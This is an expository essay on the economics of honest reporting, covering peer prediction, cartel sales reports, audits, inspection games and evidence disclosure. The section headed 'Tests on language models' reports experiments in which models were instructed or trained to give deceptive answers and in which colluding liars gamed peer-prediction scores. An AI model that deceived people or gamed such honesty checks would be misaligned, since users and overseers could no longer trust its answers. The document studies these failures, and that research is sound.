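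Suppose both partners announce their answers at the same moment. If both worked, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens 2% of the time. If one skipped the work, they disagree half the time whatever it announces, because it doesn't know what the other will announce. Suppose also that they keep working as long as their answers have always matched, and stop for good after the first mismatch. Each then averages 1.70 a month. A partner who skips one month gets 3 instead of 2 that month but takes a 50% risk of ending the arrangement, which lowers its average to 1.06. A partner who has worked has no reason to misreport either, since announcing the opposite answer would raise the chance of a mismatch from 2% to 98%.

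Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so every mismatch happens by chance. Both partners know this but still have to stop cooperating, because otherwise each would gain by cheating. They can punish less often, however, by letting a public lottery decide after each mismatch whether they stop. A 12% chance of stopping is enough to deter cheating, and the average payoff rises to 1.96.

| Chance that a working partner is right | Mismatches when both work | Payoff if every mismatch ends cooperation | Payoff with the lottery |
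|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 1.70 | 1.96 |
| 95% | 10% | 1.08 | 1.77 |
| 90% | 18% | 0.76 | 1.44 |
| 80% | 32% | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because mismatches between honest partners are so common there that the threat no longer outweighs the temptation. Babbling is still an equilibrium in every row, and under it neither partner works.

The arrangement depends on honest work making the answers more alike. Awaya and Krishna show that reports are useless when the pattern is reversed. Suppose the partners' answers match when both skip the work and copy the same newspaper, but are unrelated whenever at least one partner works. A cheater could then report coin tosses, and its reports would look exactly like those of a partner who had worked.

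In the 99% example, a partner who has cheated gains nothing by announcing one answer instead of the other. *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) gives a case in which even a cheater does best to report truthfully. Each partner receives a signal, which one could think of as a customer complaint, about once every five years. The partners discount the future at 5% a year. One partner receives a complaint without the other about once a century if both cooperate, and about once a decade if either defects. Defectors who have received a complaint can still be 75% sure that the other partner has too, so they report it. Without reports, the only equilibrium is permanent defection, with a payoff of 0. Partners who can report and can change their actions quickly enough can get at least 0.89, compared with 1 for full cooperation.

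### What silent partners can achieve

In the 99% example, one partner's conduct had no effect on what the other saw. Usually it has some effect, and partners can then cooperate a little without communicating. Awaya and Krishna prove an upper limit on how much they can cooperate this way.

The limit comes from imagining a party that switches to one action for good. The others can punish it only to the extent that their signals change. Let η be the largest change that one party's action can make to the probabilities of what the others see, let M be the largest payoff in absolute value, and let δ be the value of next month's payoff relative to this month's. Punishment can then cost the party at most

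ε = 2Mη · δ²/(1 − δ).

Any equilibrium without communication must therefore produce a mix of actions from which no party would gain more than ε by switching permanently to a single action while the others continued as before. Awaya and Krishna call such a mix an *ε-coarse correlated equilibrium* of the one-month game.

In the two partners' game, M is 3, and a partner gains 1 by skipping a month's work, whatever the other does. A partner who works a fraction x of the time would therefore gain x by never working, so x can't exceed ε. If δ is 0.9 and skipping the work changes the other's probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point, then ε is 0.049. Neither partner can then work more than 5% of the time, and their payoffs average at most 0.10. With reports and 99% accuracy, they could average about 1.96.

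The limit rises quickly with patience. At δ = 0.99, it would allow the silent partners to work up to 59% of the time, and as δ increases further it soon rules out nothing, which must happen if Sugaya is right. Silence also matters less in some other games. Awaya and Krishna describe a version of rock–paper–scissors in which, whenever both players choose the same action, each earns 10 and they receive identical signals that determine what to play next. A player who deviates gets 11 once but no longer knows what the other will do. The players can therefore keep earning 10 without communicating, even though neither can detect a deviation.

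### Sales reports in price-fixing cartels

Cartels have to solve this problem without courts, because no judge will enforce an illegal agreement. Their cooperation harms their customers, but European Commission investigations have left detailed records of how it worked. Awaya and Krishna had already applied their argument to Stigler's model in *On Communication and Collusion* (2016). They found conditions under which firms can collude almost perfectly if they exchange cheap talk, but fall well short if they don't.

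*Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes several real cartels, including one run worldwide by the five main producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, from the early 1990s until mid-1995. Buyers negotiated individually with sellers, so no firm could see its rivals' prices or sales. The members agreed on a quota for each firm, and the quotas for 1992 totaled 185,000 tons, including 73,500 for Ajinomoto and 48,000 for Archer Daniels Midland. Every month, each firm phoned or mailed its sales figures to Kanji Mimoto of Ajinomoto, who compiled them into a spreadsheet for the cartel's quarterly meetings. A firm that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from firms that had sold less than theirs.

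The makers of citric acid had a similar scheme in the same years. They reported their figures to an executive at Hoffmann-La Roche and had Swiss auditors check them. After a meeting in November 1991, Haarmann & Reimer was supposed to buy 7,000 tons from Archer Daniels Midland, and it seems to have done so. Earlier, under the International Steel Agreement of 1926, a country that exceeded its quota paid $4 for each extra ton, and a country that fell short received $2 for each missing ton.

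Some members of the lysine cartel lied. Cheil told the Commission that it had given the other producers "misleading" figures, and Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons, about 5% of its 1992 quota, from the cartel's auditors. The cartel was still largely successful. In another cartel, for carbonless paper, the Commission found that the figures exchanged had been accurate.

In Harrington and Skrzypacz's model, each firm pays a fixed sum z for every ton it reports selling, and the others share the money equally. With five firms, a firm that takes a sale from a rival pays z and gives up the z/4 it would have received. This affects its pricing like a cost increase of 1.25z per ton, so all firms charge more. But a firm saves z for each ton it hides, so it is not obvious why it would report honestly.

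The total of reported sales deters firms from misreporting. If the total is lower than usual, the cartel is more likely to collapse into ordinary competition, and each ton a firm hides raises that risk. A firm might overstate its sales to keep the cartel alive, but then the total could exceed the most that buyers could have wanted, which also risks a collapse.

If everyone knew the size of the market exactly, a single hidden ton would show up in the total. Unexpected changes in demand provide cover. In the simplest version of the model, very patient firms can sustain honest reports if

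μ/(m̄ − μ) > n − 1,

where n is the number of firms, μ is average demand and m̄ is the highest possible demand. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, five firms can manage this as long as the highest demand is less than 5/3 of the lowest. Three firms can manage if it is less than three times the lowest.

Honesty is expensive even then, because the cartel must sometimes collapse after months in which demand really was weak. Harrington and Skrzypacz's formula for profits implies that the firms keep a share 1 − (n − 1)(m̄ − μ)/μ of the extra profit from collusion. For five firms this gives:

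| Unexpected change in demand, up or down | Share of the extra profit that five firms keep |
|---|---|
| up to 5% | 80% |
| up to 10% | 60% |
| up to 20% | 20% |
| 25% or more | none |

Harrington and Skrzypacz think the condition is realistic for goods like lysine, because firms can foresee most changes in demand for them. The records support most of the model, including the quotas, reports and transfers. They contain little about when a cartel would have collapsed, so the deterrent that keeps reports honest has the least evidence of any part of the model. Auditors may also have helped make the reports accurate, though they help less than they seem to, because a firm can prove a sale with an invoice but has no document to prove that it made no other sales.

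Antitrust authorities let firms share their combined sales through a third party, on the grounds that a total doesn't reveal who has cheated. Awaya and Krishna (2020) examine this reasoning in *Information exchange in cartels*. Harrington and Skrzypacz's model gives one reason to doubt it. In their model, the total alone discourages firms from hiding sales, and the cartel needs each firm's own figure only to work out who owes what.

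### Whether people notice the pattern

In *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information*, Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested in the laboratory whether people can use mismatched signals to detect cheating. Students at the University of Konstanz played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with an 80% chance after each round that the game would continue. They could chat for two minutes before the first round. After each round, both players saw a signal about each player's action, and each signal was wrong 20% of the time. In one treatment, the errors were independent. In the other, the two signals always matched if the players had chosen the same action, so different signals proved that exactly one player had defected. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the signals had a 68% chance of differing.

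Under the theory's assumptions, the players could sustain cooperation only in the second treatment, where it required a continuation probability of at least 54%, compared with 81% in the first. More than half of the subjects in the second treatment adopted strategies that depended on whether the signals matched. Most of these subjects cooperated until the first mismatch and defected in every round after that.

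Yet cooperation was no higher than with independent signals. Subjects who couldn't be sure that a bad signal meant cheating often let it pass. Those who could be sure punished more, and their most common strategy was never to forgive. People can read the pattern, as the theory assumes, but contrary to the theory they don't need it to cooperate.

Everyone in this experiment could see both signals, so nobody had to report anything. Bao and colleagues describe it as the case in which all reports are truthful, so it doesn't show whether people would report honestly when a mismatch could end a profitable relationship. Ostrom and colleagues, cited by Awaya and Krishna, studied groups that share a resource such as a fishery. Groups that could talk between rounds cooperated more than those that could talk only at the start. They may have used the time to compare what they had seen, but they may also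 have renewed promises or scolded each other.

### Paying for forecasts

Partners and cartels reward matching reports with continued cooperation. Someone who needs honest reports from people with no such relationship can use money instead, which is easiest when the truth eventually becomes known.

Suppose a company asks an analyst how likely a product is to succeed, and the analyst thinks the probability is 70%. If the company pays $100 times the stated probability when the product succeeds, and $100 times one minus that probability when it fails, the analyst can expect to earn more by exaggerating. The expected payment is $58 for reporting 70% and $70 for reporting 100%.

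A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula under which forecasters expect to earn the most by stating the probability they believe. One such rule pays $100 × (1 − (x − q)²), where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the product succeeds and 0 if it fails. An analyst who believes p but states q expects to earn $100 × (p − q)² less than by stating p. For example, an analyst who believes 70% expects to earn $79 by stating 70% and $75 by stating 90%. Another proper rule pays according to the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

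These rules work for forecasters who care only about the payment. Suppose the analyst also works for the team developing the product, and a higher forecast brings the team a larger budget, worth $40 × q to the analyst. The analyst then does best by forecasting 90% instead of 70%. As in Kartik's model of lying costs, a reader who knows the bias can subtract it. Otherwise the company has to increase the payment. Multiplying it by ten shrinks the exaggeration from 20 percentage points to 2.

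The forecast may also determine whether it can be checked. If the company cancels every product with a forecast below 50%, it never learns whether those forecasts were right. An analyst who wants to stop a rival's product can then give it a forecast below 50% without being proved wrong.

### Paying for reports when the truth never comes out

In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction*, which pays people according to how well their reports predict someone else's, so the payer never needs to learn the truth. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), they showed that if all reporters start from the same beliefs, telling the truth is each one's single best choice as long as the others do too.

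Suppose two reviewers separately try the same products. Nine products in ten are good, and each reviewer forms the right impression 80% of the time. Both will have a good impression of 58% of the products, both will have a poor impression of 10%, and they will differ on the other 32%.

Simply paying reviewers to agree would not make their reports honest. A reviewer with a poor impression knows that most products are good, and puts the chance that the other reviewer had a good impression at 62%, so saying "good" gives the better chance of agreement.

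The payment therefore has to be larger for agreement that is more surprising. One formula takes the probability of the other's report given one's own, divides it by the probability of the other's report without that information, and pays in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio. At $100 per unit, this gives:

| Own report | Other says "good" | Other says "poor" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | $5.7 | −$18.4 |
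| "Poor" | −$18.4 | $39.2 |

If the other reviewer is honest, the average payments are:

| Own impression | Reports it truthfully | Reports the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Good | $0.5 | −$6.0 |
| Poor | $3.7 | −$3.6 |

Honest reporting earns a reviewer more in both cases. Reporting "poor" is risky, but a reviewer with a poor impression is more likely than anyone else to find that the other reviewer agrees.

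A mediator between a buyer and a seller can use the same method if their valuations are related. It can add a bet to each party's terms that pays more when the other's report is one that an honest party would have predicted. In the reviewers' case, subtracting $0.5 from every payment for "good" and $3.7 from every payment for "poor" means that an honest reporter breaks even on average, while a liar loses an average of $4.1 or $9.7. The mediator can make the bets as large as it likes without the extra payments to honest parties that cause the loss in Myerson and Satterthwaite's result. But the bets work only for parties who can afford to lose them and who agree with the mediator on the exact probabilities.

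Peer prediction also fails if a reporter's impression doesn't help predict the report used to score them. *Theorist Toolbox*, which describes tools for economic research by language models, gives an example. One of its methods was meant to get honest grades through peer prediction, but it compared each grade with a statistic that was, by construction, unrelated to the grader's own information. Graders would have done at least as well by always giving the same grade, and the method's internal reviewer rejected the idea.

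### Ways to beat the payments

The two reviewers can earn more if both ignore the product and always say "poor". Each then collects $39.2 every time, compared with an average of $1.3 for honesty. This is also an equilibrium, since a reviewer who says "good" when the other says "poor" pays $18.4. The reviewers don't need to meet to arrange this, as long as each guesses that the other has also noticed that it pays more.

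One remedy is to replace the fixed table with a third party who predicts the reports and is rewarded for accuracy by a proper scoring rule. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses such a scheme, adapted from Schoenebeck and Yu. An expert predicts one participant's answer, sees a second participant's answer, and then predicts again. The second participant earns the increase in the log probability that the expert assigns to the first participant's actual answer. If everyone always says "poor", an expert who knows this predicts "poor" with certainty from the start, so no answer can improve the prediction and the participants earn nothing.

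Qiu and colleagues state that in this scheme no equilibrium rewards participants more than honesty does, if everyone starts with the same beliefs. Some other equilibria reward them equally. For example, if the reviewers always swapped "good" and "poor", and the expert knew this, their answers would be just as useful for prediction. For people with different beliefs, they prove that honesty is close to the best choice if there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same varied population, because a lie tailored to one expert's beliefs then gains little from the others.

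These guarantees concern equilibria, or one party who lies while the others are honest. They don't cover a group that agrees to lie together, and the tools that help honest partners also help such groups. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) models this in academic peer review, where strangers can now openly recruit each other to give favourable reviews. Two reviewers who expect to need each other again can sustain such a deal in the same way as a cartel. The paper points out that earlier designs for honest reviewing, including peer prediction, mostly assumed that reviewers had no interest in a particular result. The hard part of a corrupt deal was writing a favourable review that would convince the other reviewers, and language models have made this easy. The paper cites estimates that 15–21% of reviews at recent leading conferences show signs of help from language models, though such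 help need not be corrupt.

Even a single reviewer with a stake in the decision can gain by lying. In the example, a reviewer with a poor impression loses $7.3 on average by saying "good". If saying "good" raises the product's chance of approval by 50 percentage points, a reviewer who would gain more than about $15 from approval will lie. The payer can discourage this by multiplying all the payments, but the penalties grow too, and an honest reviewer with a poor impression would still pay the penalty 62% of the time. If the decision were whether to approve a billion-dollar product, the payer could hardly find reviewers willing to accept bets that large.

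### Tests on language models

Qiu and colleagues tried their scheme on language models. People increasingly ask these models questions whose answers they can't easily check. The usual substitute is to have another model judge the answers, which works badly if the judge is easy to fool. The participating models had up to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count roughly indicates a model's size. The questions came from existing tests with known answers in 85 subject areas, but the scoring did not use those answers.

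In the main training experiment, they first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores over answers with low ones. The expert was a model with only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the participants' size. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than the same training with a 7-billion-parameter model as a conventional judge.

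Peer prediction became better at telling honest answers from deceptive ones as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size. Conventional judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues explain the small expert's advantage by comparing it to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so the witness's honesty makes little difference. A weak juror has to rely on the witness, so the juror's predictions improve a lot if the witness is honest and get much worse if the witness lies.

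The results for individual questions are weaker. When an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered the same question, the honest copy scored higher between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the models involved, where guessing would give 50%. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical subjects, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where less accurate answers tended to score higher. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models start from more similar beliefs in scientific subjects. Because the scores measure how well one answer predicts others, a mistake that many models share can score well.

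Lying majorities were a problem here too. With four participants and an expert of about the same size, a single liar scored worse than the honest participants, but when two or three of the four lied, the liars scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest participants still scored better when half the participants lied, and results were mixed when three of the four did. Even then, a liar who alone switched to honesty would generally have scored higher. The liars were copies of one model with the same instruction to deceive, and they hadn't agreed on what to say, so liars who could coordinate might do better.

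In most of the tests, the deceptive models lied because Qiu and colleagues had told them to. The results were similar for a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human ratings. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The training also used a fixed set of answers that the expert had already scored, so the model could not try new answers to see which scored higher. Longer training, with new answers scored along the way, would be a harder test because the model could discover false answers that raise its score.

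## Checking reports with audits and hard evidence

Comparing reports fails when the reporters share a mistake or a motive to lie, and it isn't possible when only one party knows the facts. In either case, someone has to examine the facts directly. This usually costs money, so an auditor checks only some reports and relies on the risk of exposure to keep the others honest.

### How many audits it takes

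Suppose that, compared with telling the truth, a party gains g from a lie that nobody detects and loses L from one that somebody does. An auditor checks each report with probability a, and a check exposes a lie with probability v. The chance of exposure is then av, so a lie yields (1 − av)g − avL on average. Honesty pays when this is zero or less, which means

av ≥ g/(g + L).

If g = 10 and L = 40, the chance of exposure must be at least 0.2. If a check exposes a false report half the time, the auditor has to check 40% of reports. If it did so only one time in ten, even checking every report would not be enough.

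Heavier penalties can reduce the need for audits. If L rises to 90, the auditor needs to check only 20% of reports, and if it rises to 990, only 2%. According to the economist Dominic Spengler's summary, Gary Becker concluded in 1968 that the best deterrent combines the heaviest possible penalty with the least possible effort at detection.

In practice, L is usually limited. If the auditor can only take back what the lie gained, L is 0 and every lie must be exposed. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) points out that audits after the event can be weaker still, because someone who lied to get a scarce resource has already had some benefit from it before the audit.

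Partners who deal with each other repeatedly can punish lying with exclusion. *Enforcing Honesty in Assured Information Sharing within a Distributed System* (Layfield, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham) models intelligence agencies that trade data, sometimes spend resources verifying what they receive, and permanently cut off any partner they catch lying. Let R be the gain from lying in one exchange divided by the gain from an honest exchange, and let δ be the chance that the dealings continue. The paper's printed threshold contains an algebra error, but its equations imply that honesty is the better choice when each agency verifies more than a fraction (R − 1)(1 − δ)/δ of its exchanges. If R is 1.5 and δ is 0.9, verifying 6% is enough. If δ is only 0.5, they must verify more than half.

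### Why a promise to audit may not be believed

These calculations take the audit rate as given. But if the threat of audits makes everyone honest, the audits find nothing, and the auditor could save money by skipping them. Reporters who realise this will start lying again.

Game theorists call this situation the *inspection game*. Let k be the cost of an audit, v the chance that it detects a lie, and B the benefit to the auditor of catching one, such as the damage it prevents. If a share x of reports are lies, an audit brings an average benefit of xvB, so auditing is worthwhile only if x is at least k/(vB). With k = 2, B = 20 and v = 0.5, this threshold is 20%. If fewer reporters lied, the auditor would stop auditing, and then everyone would lie. If more lied, the auditor would check every report, and then nobody would lie. In the only equilibrium, 20% of reporters lie and the auditor checks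 40% of reports, which leaves both sides indifferent between their options.

| Change from the example | Reporters who lie | Reports audited |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% |
| Penalty L rises from 40 to 90 | 20% | 20% |
| Audit cost k falls from 2 to 1 | 10% | 40% |
| Benefit of a catch B rises from 20 to 40 | 10% | 40% |
| Checks expose every lie | 10% | 20% |

In this model, a heavier penalty reduces auditing and leaves lying unchanged. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) used this kind of reasoning against the view that heavier penalties reduce crime. Lying in the model falls only if audits become cheaper or more accurate, or if the auditor gains more from catching a lie.

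An auditor that can commit to an audit rate does much better. If each undetected lie does damage of 20, the auditor loses an average of 4 per report in the equilibrium without commitment. If it could commit to checking 40% of reports, or very slightly more, everyone would be honest and it would lose only the 0.8 it spends on audits. Heavier penalties would then help, as Becker expected. Raising L to 90 would reduce the loss to 0.4. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, use the term *leadership* for an inspector announcing a binding strategy first. A law that fixes the number of random audits could provide such a commitment, as could a budget that the auditor can spend only on audits.

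### A lender who can commit

*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies parties who can make this commitment. In the model, one party privately learns how much it has, and others can find out only by paying to verify it. The parties agree in advance when they will verify and keep to the agreement.

Suppose a borrower needs 30 for a project that will return anything from 0 to 100, with every amount equally likely. Only the borrower sees the return, and verifying it costs the lender 5. The repayment has to be the same for every report the lender doesn't verify, because the borrower would otherwise report whichever of those returns required the smallest payment. A suitable contract therefore sets a fixed repayment of 40, and the lender verifies the return only if the borrower claims to have less than that, in which case the lender takes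 the whole return.

The lender receives 40 in 60% of cases. In the other 40% it receives 20 on average and spends 5 on verification, so its expected return is 30 and it breaks even. Verification costs 2 per loan on average, compared with 5 if the lender checked every time. This contract is ordinary debt with bankruptcy, and Townsend's theory helps explain why firms issue bonds with fixed payments.

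The contract also depends on the lender keeping a promise to check claims of poverty. Borrowers default only when they really have too little, so the lender knows that such a claim is true and would save 5 by skipping the check. But if borrowers expected the lender to skip it, they would all claim to be poor. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) finds the same feature in a model of group decisions, where the person in charge commits to costly checks that never find a liar.

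Later work extended the idea. According to *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026), Border and Sobel (1987) chose payments and audit probabilities together to deter people from understating their wealth, and Ben-Porath and colleagues (2014) found the best way to allocate something when checks are costly and no money changes hands.

### Do heavier penalties deter people?

*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) tested the inspection game with 196 subjects at the University of Leipzig. Some subjects could steal from each other, gaining 5 points per theft. Others could pay 5 points to inspect them and earn 10 for each theft they uncovered. The penalty was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. In equilibrium, subjects would steal 50% of the time under both penalties, while the higher penalty would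 reduce inspections from 83% to 20%.

The heavier penalty reduced theft. It also reduced inspections, but by less than predicted. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people don't fully allow for how inspectors will respond to it. If so, punishment should work less well against organisations with the time and staff to study how their inspectors behave, though the experiment did not test this.

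In *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014), fines also reduced violations, as the theory predicted for the version of the game used there. The theory predicts that penalties have no effect only if B stays the same when L changes. If the inspector keeps the fine, for example, a heavier fine raises both.

In *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) argue that penalties work even without such limits on reasoning. In their simulations, citizens and inspectors copy more successful members of their own group. Crime tends to die out when penalties are high or only slightly above the gain from crime, while intermediate penalties work least well. This supports their argument less than it seems to, because nobody in the model can adopt a strategy that has died out, so once there are no criminals left, crime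 cannot return even if all the inspectors stop working.

Reporters must also know the audit rate for it to influence them. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, ran an online experiment with 675 people in groups of three, in which one member could take 1,500 points intended for the German Red Cross. This person knew the penalty but not the chance of detection. By the audit formula, a penalty of 1,300 should deter a purely selfish taker when the chance of detection is at least 54%. When someone had deliberately chosen the penalty, enforcers chose more monitoring at higher penalties, the reverse of what the inspection game predicts. But potential takers' average estimate of the chance of detection was about the same at every penalty, so the extra monitoring could do little to deter them. An auditor who increases its checks should therefore announce the increase in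 a way that others can verify.

### Honest reports that fail the check

Checks can also flag true reports. In the worked example at the start, a check that never flagged a true report had to catch only a third of the opportunists' false claims.

The parties in that example began with odds of 4 to 1 that the other was a conditional cooperator, and needed odds of 6 to 1 to cooperate. A clean result must therefore be at least 1.5 times as likely after a true claim as after a false one. If the check wrongly flags 10% of true claims, the other 90% pass, so at most 60% of false claims may pass and the check must catch at least 40% of them.

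Suppose both parties see both results and cooperate only if both are clean. Two conditional cooperators then both pass with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so 19% of honest pairs fail.

| False-alarm rate | False claims the check must catch | Honest pairs that fail to clear it | Conditional cooperator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0% | 2.40 |
| 10% | 40% | 19% | 1.94 |
| 20% | 47% | 36% | 1.54 |
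| 30% | 53% | 51% | 1.18 |

The last column assumes that the check is barely good enough. Even at a false-alarm rate of 30%, conditional cooperators do better than the 0 they get without a check. But in the second row, half of the flagged parties are honest, because there are four times as many conditional cooperators as opportunists.

A second check for anyone who fails the first would reduce false alarms to 1% if the errors are independent. But it would also give opportunists another chance to pass, so each check would have to catch 58% of false claims instead of 40%. The parties would have to pay for a better check to protect honest members without letting in more dishonest ones.

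False alarms also make audits less effective as a deterrent, because honest reporters sometimes pay the penalty too. If f is the false-alarm rate, honesty pays only when

a ≥ g/(v(g + L) − fL).

With the original numbers and f = 0.1, the auditor must check 48% of reports instead of 40%, and an honest reporter loses 1.9 on average. Increasing L to 90 cuts the share checked to 24% but raises the honest reporter's average loss to 2.2. Becker's advice to rely on severe penalties therefore looks worse when checks are sometimes wrong, especially if honest parties can avoid the risk by refusing to take part.

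### When silence counts as bad news

Sometimes the reporting party can prove its claim. A certificate, invoice or recording is *hard evidence* if its holder can withhold but not forge it. Examining such evidence may take the listener almost no time or money, so the listener doesn't have to commit to expensive checks. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* notes that in some models of evidence, unlike models of audits, the person in charge doesn't need to commit to anything.

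The listener doesn't have to demand the evidence. Suppose a safety inspector gives many firms certificates with scores from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each firm decides whether to show its certificate to customers. If customers assumed that silent firms were average, at 3, firms with a 4 or 5 would show their certificates. The remaining firms would average 2, so those with a 3 would also do better to show theirs. That would lower the average of the silent firms to 1.5, so firms with a 2 would show theirs too. Only firms with a 1 would then have nothing to gain by showing their certificates, and customers would correctly take silence to mean a 1.

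Economists call this *unravelling*. It only works if customers know that every firm has a certificate. Suppose half the firms have none, and that having one is unrelated to safety. If firms with a 1 or 2 hide their certificates, the firms that show nothing average about 2.6. Firms with a 3 still do better by showing theirs, but firms with a 1 or 2 do better by hiding theirs, because customers can't distinguish them from firms without certificates. Firms without certificates lose out, because customers rate them below their true average of 3.

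Disclosure can also be incomplete because it costs something. A firm with a 2 can gain at most 1 point by showing its certificate, so it won't show it if the cost exceeds that gain.

A party may also choose which evidence to show. If an unsafe product passes a test 10% of the time, a firm that runs ten independent tests on it has a 65% chance of at least one pass. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who announces one public test but can then run others privately and disclose only some of the results. The sender can do worse than if it could commit to the public test alone, because the receiver trusts good results less when bad ones may be hidden. This happens when the receiver is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests the sender can run and the sender could gain by picking among the results.

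Finally, silence may not have an obvious worst meaning. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) cites a proof by Hagenbach and colleagues that unravelling always occurs if there are no cycles among the types that want to pass for one another. Firms with safety scores meet this condition because they all want to pass for firms with higher scores. An army whose weak point could be in the north or the south does not. If the weak point is in the north, the army wants the enemy to look in the south, and vice versa, so the enemy has no single worst interpretation of the army's silence.

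People are also less suspicious of silence than the theory assumes. In a laboratory experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Jin, Luca and Martin had senders decide whether to disclose a number to receivers who had to guess it. Senders disclosed good numbers but often withheld less favourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the withheld numbers unless they received repeated feedback. Senders who stayed silent generally expected this, so withholding the number was a sensible choice. This matches the experiments on cheap talk, where receivers also failed to work out why senders had chosen a vague message. Compulsory disclosure can therefore help even where the theory predicts that parties would disclose voluntarily.

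### Disclosure with conditions attached

Evidence that proves one fact often reveals another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 proposes a division, and Country 2 must accept it or fight. Country 2 may be weak or strong, and any inspection that proved its strength would also reveal a weak point in its defences.

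Suppose the territory is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. Country 2 would win 30% of the time if it were weak and 70% if it were strong, and Country 1 thinks there is a 20% chance that it is strong. A weak Country 2 would accept 20, while a strong one would need 60. Country 1 does best by offering 20, which gives it 68 on average, compared with 40 if it offers 60. So if Country 2 is strong, war breaks out and Country 2 gets 60 on average.

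If inspectors could prove that Country 2 is strong without revealing its weak point, Country 1 would offer it 60 and avoid the war. But inspection also reveals the weak point, which lets Country 1 launch a sneak attack. If the attack reduces Country 2's payoff by 15, inspection leaves Country 2 with 45. Country 2 therefore refuses inspection, and the two countries fight a war that wastes 20.

Both countries would gain if Country 2 agreed to inspection in exchange for a commitment from Country 1 to offer a strong opponent 65 and not to attack the weak point. A strong Country 2 would get 65 instead of 60. Country 1's average would rise from 68 to 71, assuming it still offers a weak opponent 20. A claim of strength without inspection could not support this bargain, because a weak Country 2 would make the same claim.

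DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise this in a *commitment game*. Each party chooses a device, such as a computer program, which decides on its behalf both what to disclose and how to act. Each device can read the others' devices before deciding. In the equilibrium they construct, the parties first settle on a target outcome and all use the same kind of device, which follows these rules:

- It discloses its owner's private information to every party that uses the agreed device.
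- If everyone uses the agreed device, it carries out its part of the target outcome.
- If one party uses a different device, the others share information among themselves but not with that party, and take the action that punishes it most.

They prove that this can achieve any feasible outcome in which every type of every party expects at least as much as it could secure against the others' worst punishment. These include efficient outcomes that Myerson and Satterthwaite ruled out for ordinary bargaining. For example, the buyer with a value of 0.6 and the seller with a cost of 0.4 could show each other their valuations and trade at 0.5. Neither could gain by misreporting, because the devices act on proof instead of reports.

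The efficiency result needs conditions that are hard to meet. Each party must be able to prove its private information, but often no document proves how much a buyer wants something. Each must also be able to see that the other's device controls what the other will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither current human institutions nor current AI systems have the transparency and commitment abilities their model requires.

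Programs that decide by predicting each other face a further difficulty, since each would have to simulate the other simulating it, without end. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, each program discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, which eventually ends the chain of simulations. A shared source of randomness makes the programs do this together. A party can exploit the arrangement slightly by departing from it, but if ε is 1%, it gains at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game. The arrangement also lets a program cooperate with others that behave suitably, even if their code differs from its own.

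Reading a program's code could also reveal the private information the program was supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module, or letting copies of the programs inspect each other inside a secure box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything it shouldn't. Separately developed systems may not be able to understand each other's commitments. The parties also still have to bargain over which efficient outcome to aim for. In the war example, Country 1 would prefer to commit to an offer of 60, while Country 2 would hold out for as much as 80. If Country 2 is strong, an offer of 80 leaves Country 1 no better off than fighting.

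### Leniency for those who report themselves

Auditors can also give violators a reason to come forward. Kaplow and Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that an enforcer can do this without weakening deterrence.

Suppose a firm that breaks a rule has a 20% chance of being caught and fined 50, so its expected fine is 10. If the enforcer charges slightly less than 10 to any firm that reports itself, a violator pays less on average by confessing. Breaking the rule still costs almost 10, so almost as many firms are deterred.

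The enforcer saves money and learns more. If 20 of 100 firms break the rule, and the enforcer audits 40% of firms and detects half of the violations among those it audits, it makes 40 audits and finds four violators. With leniency, all 20 report themselves, and the enforcer needs only 32 audits to check the other 80 at the same rate. But it must do those audits even though it expects to find nothing, so the scheme depends on the same kind of commitment as Townsend's loan contract.

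The discount also has to be the right size. A firm that gained 7 from a violation would commit it and confess if self-reporting cost only 5. But firms that underestimate the chance of exposure will think a charge of 10 is too high and stay silent.

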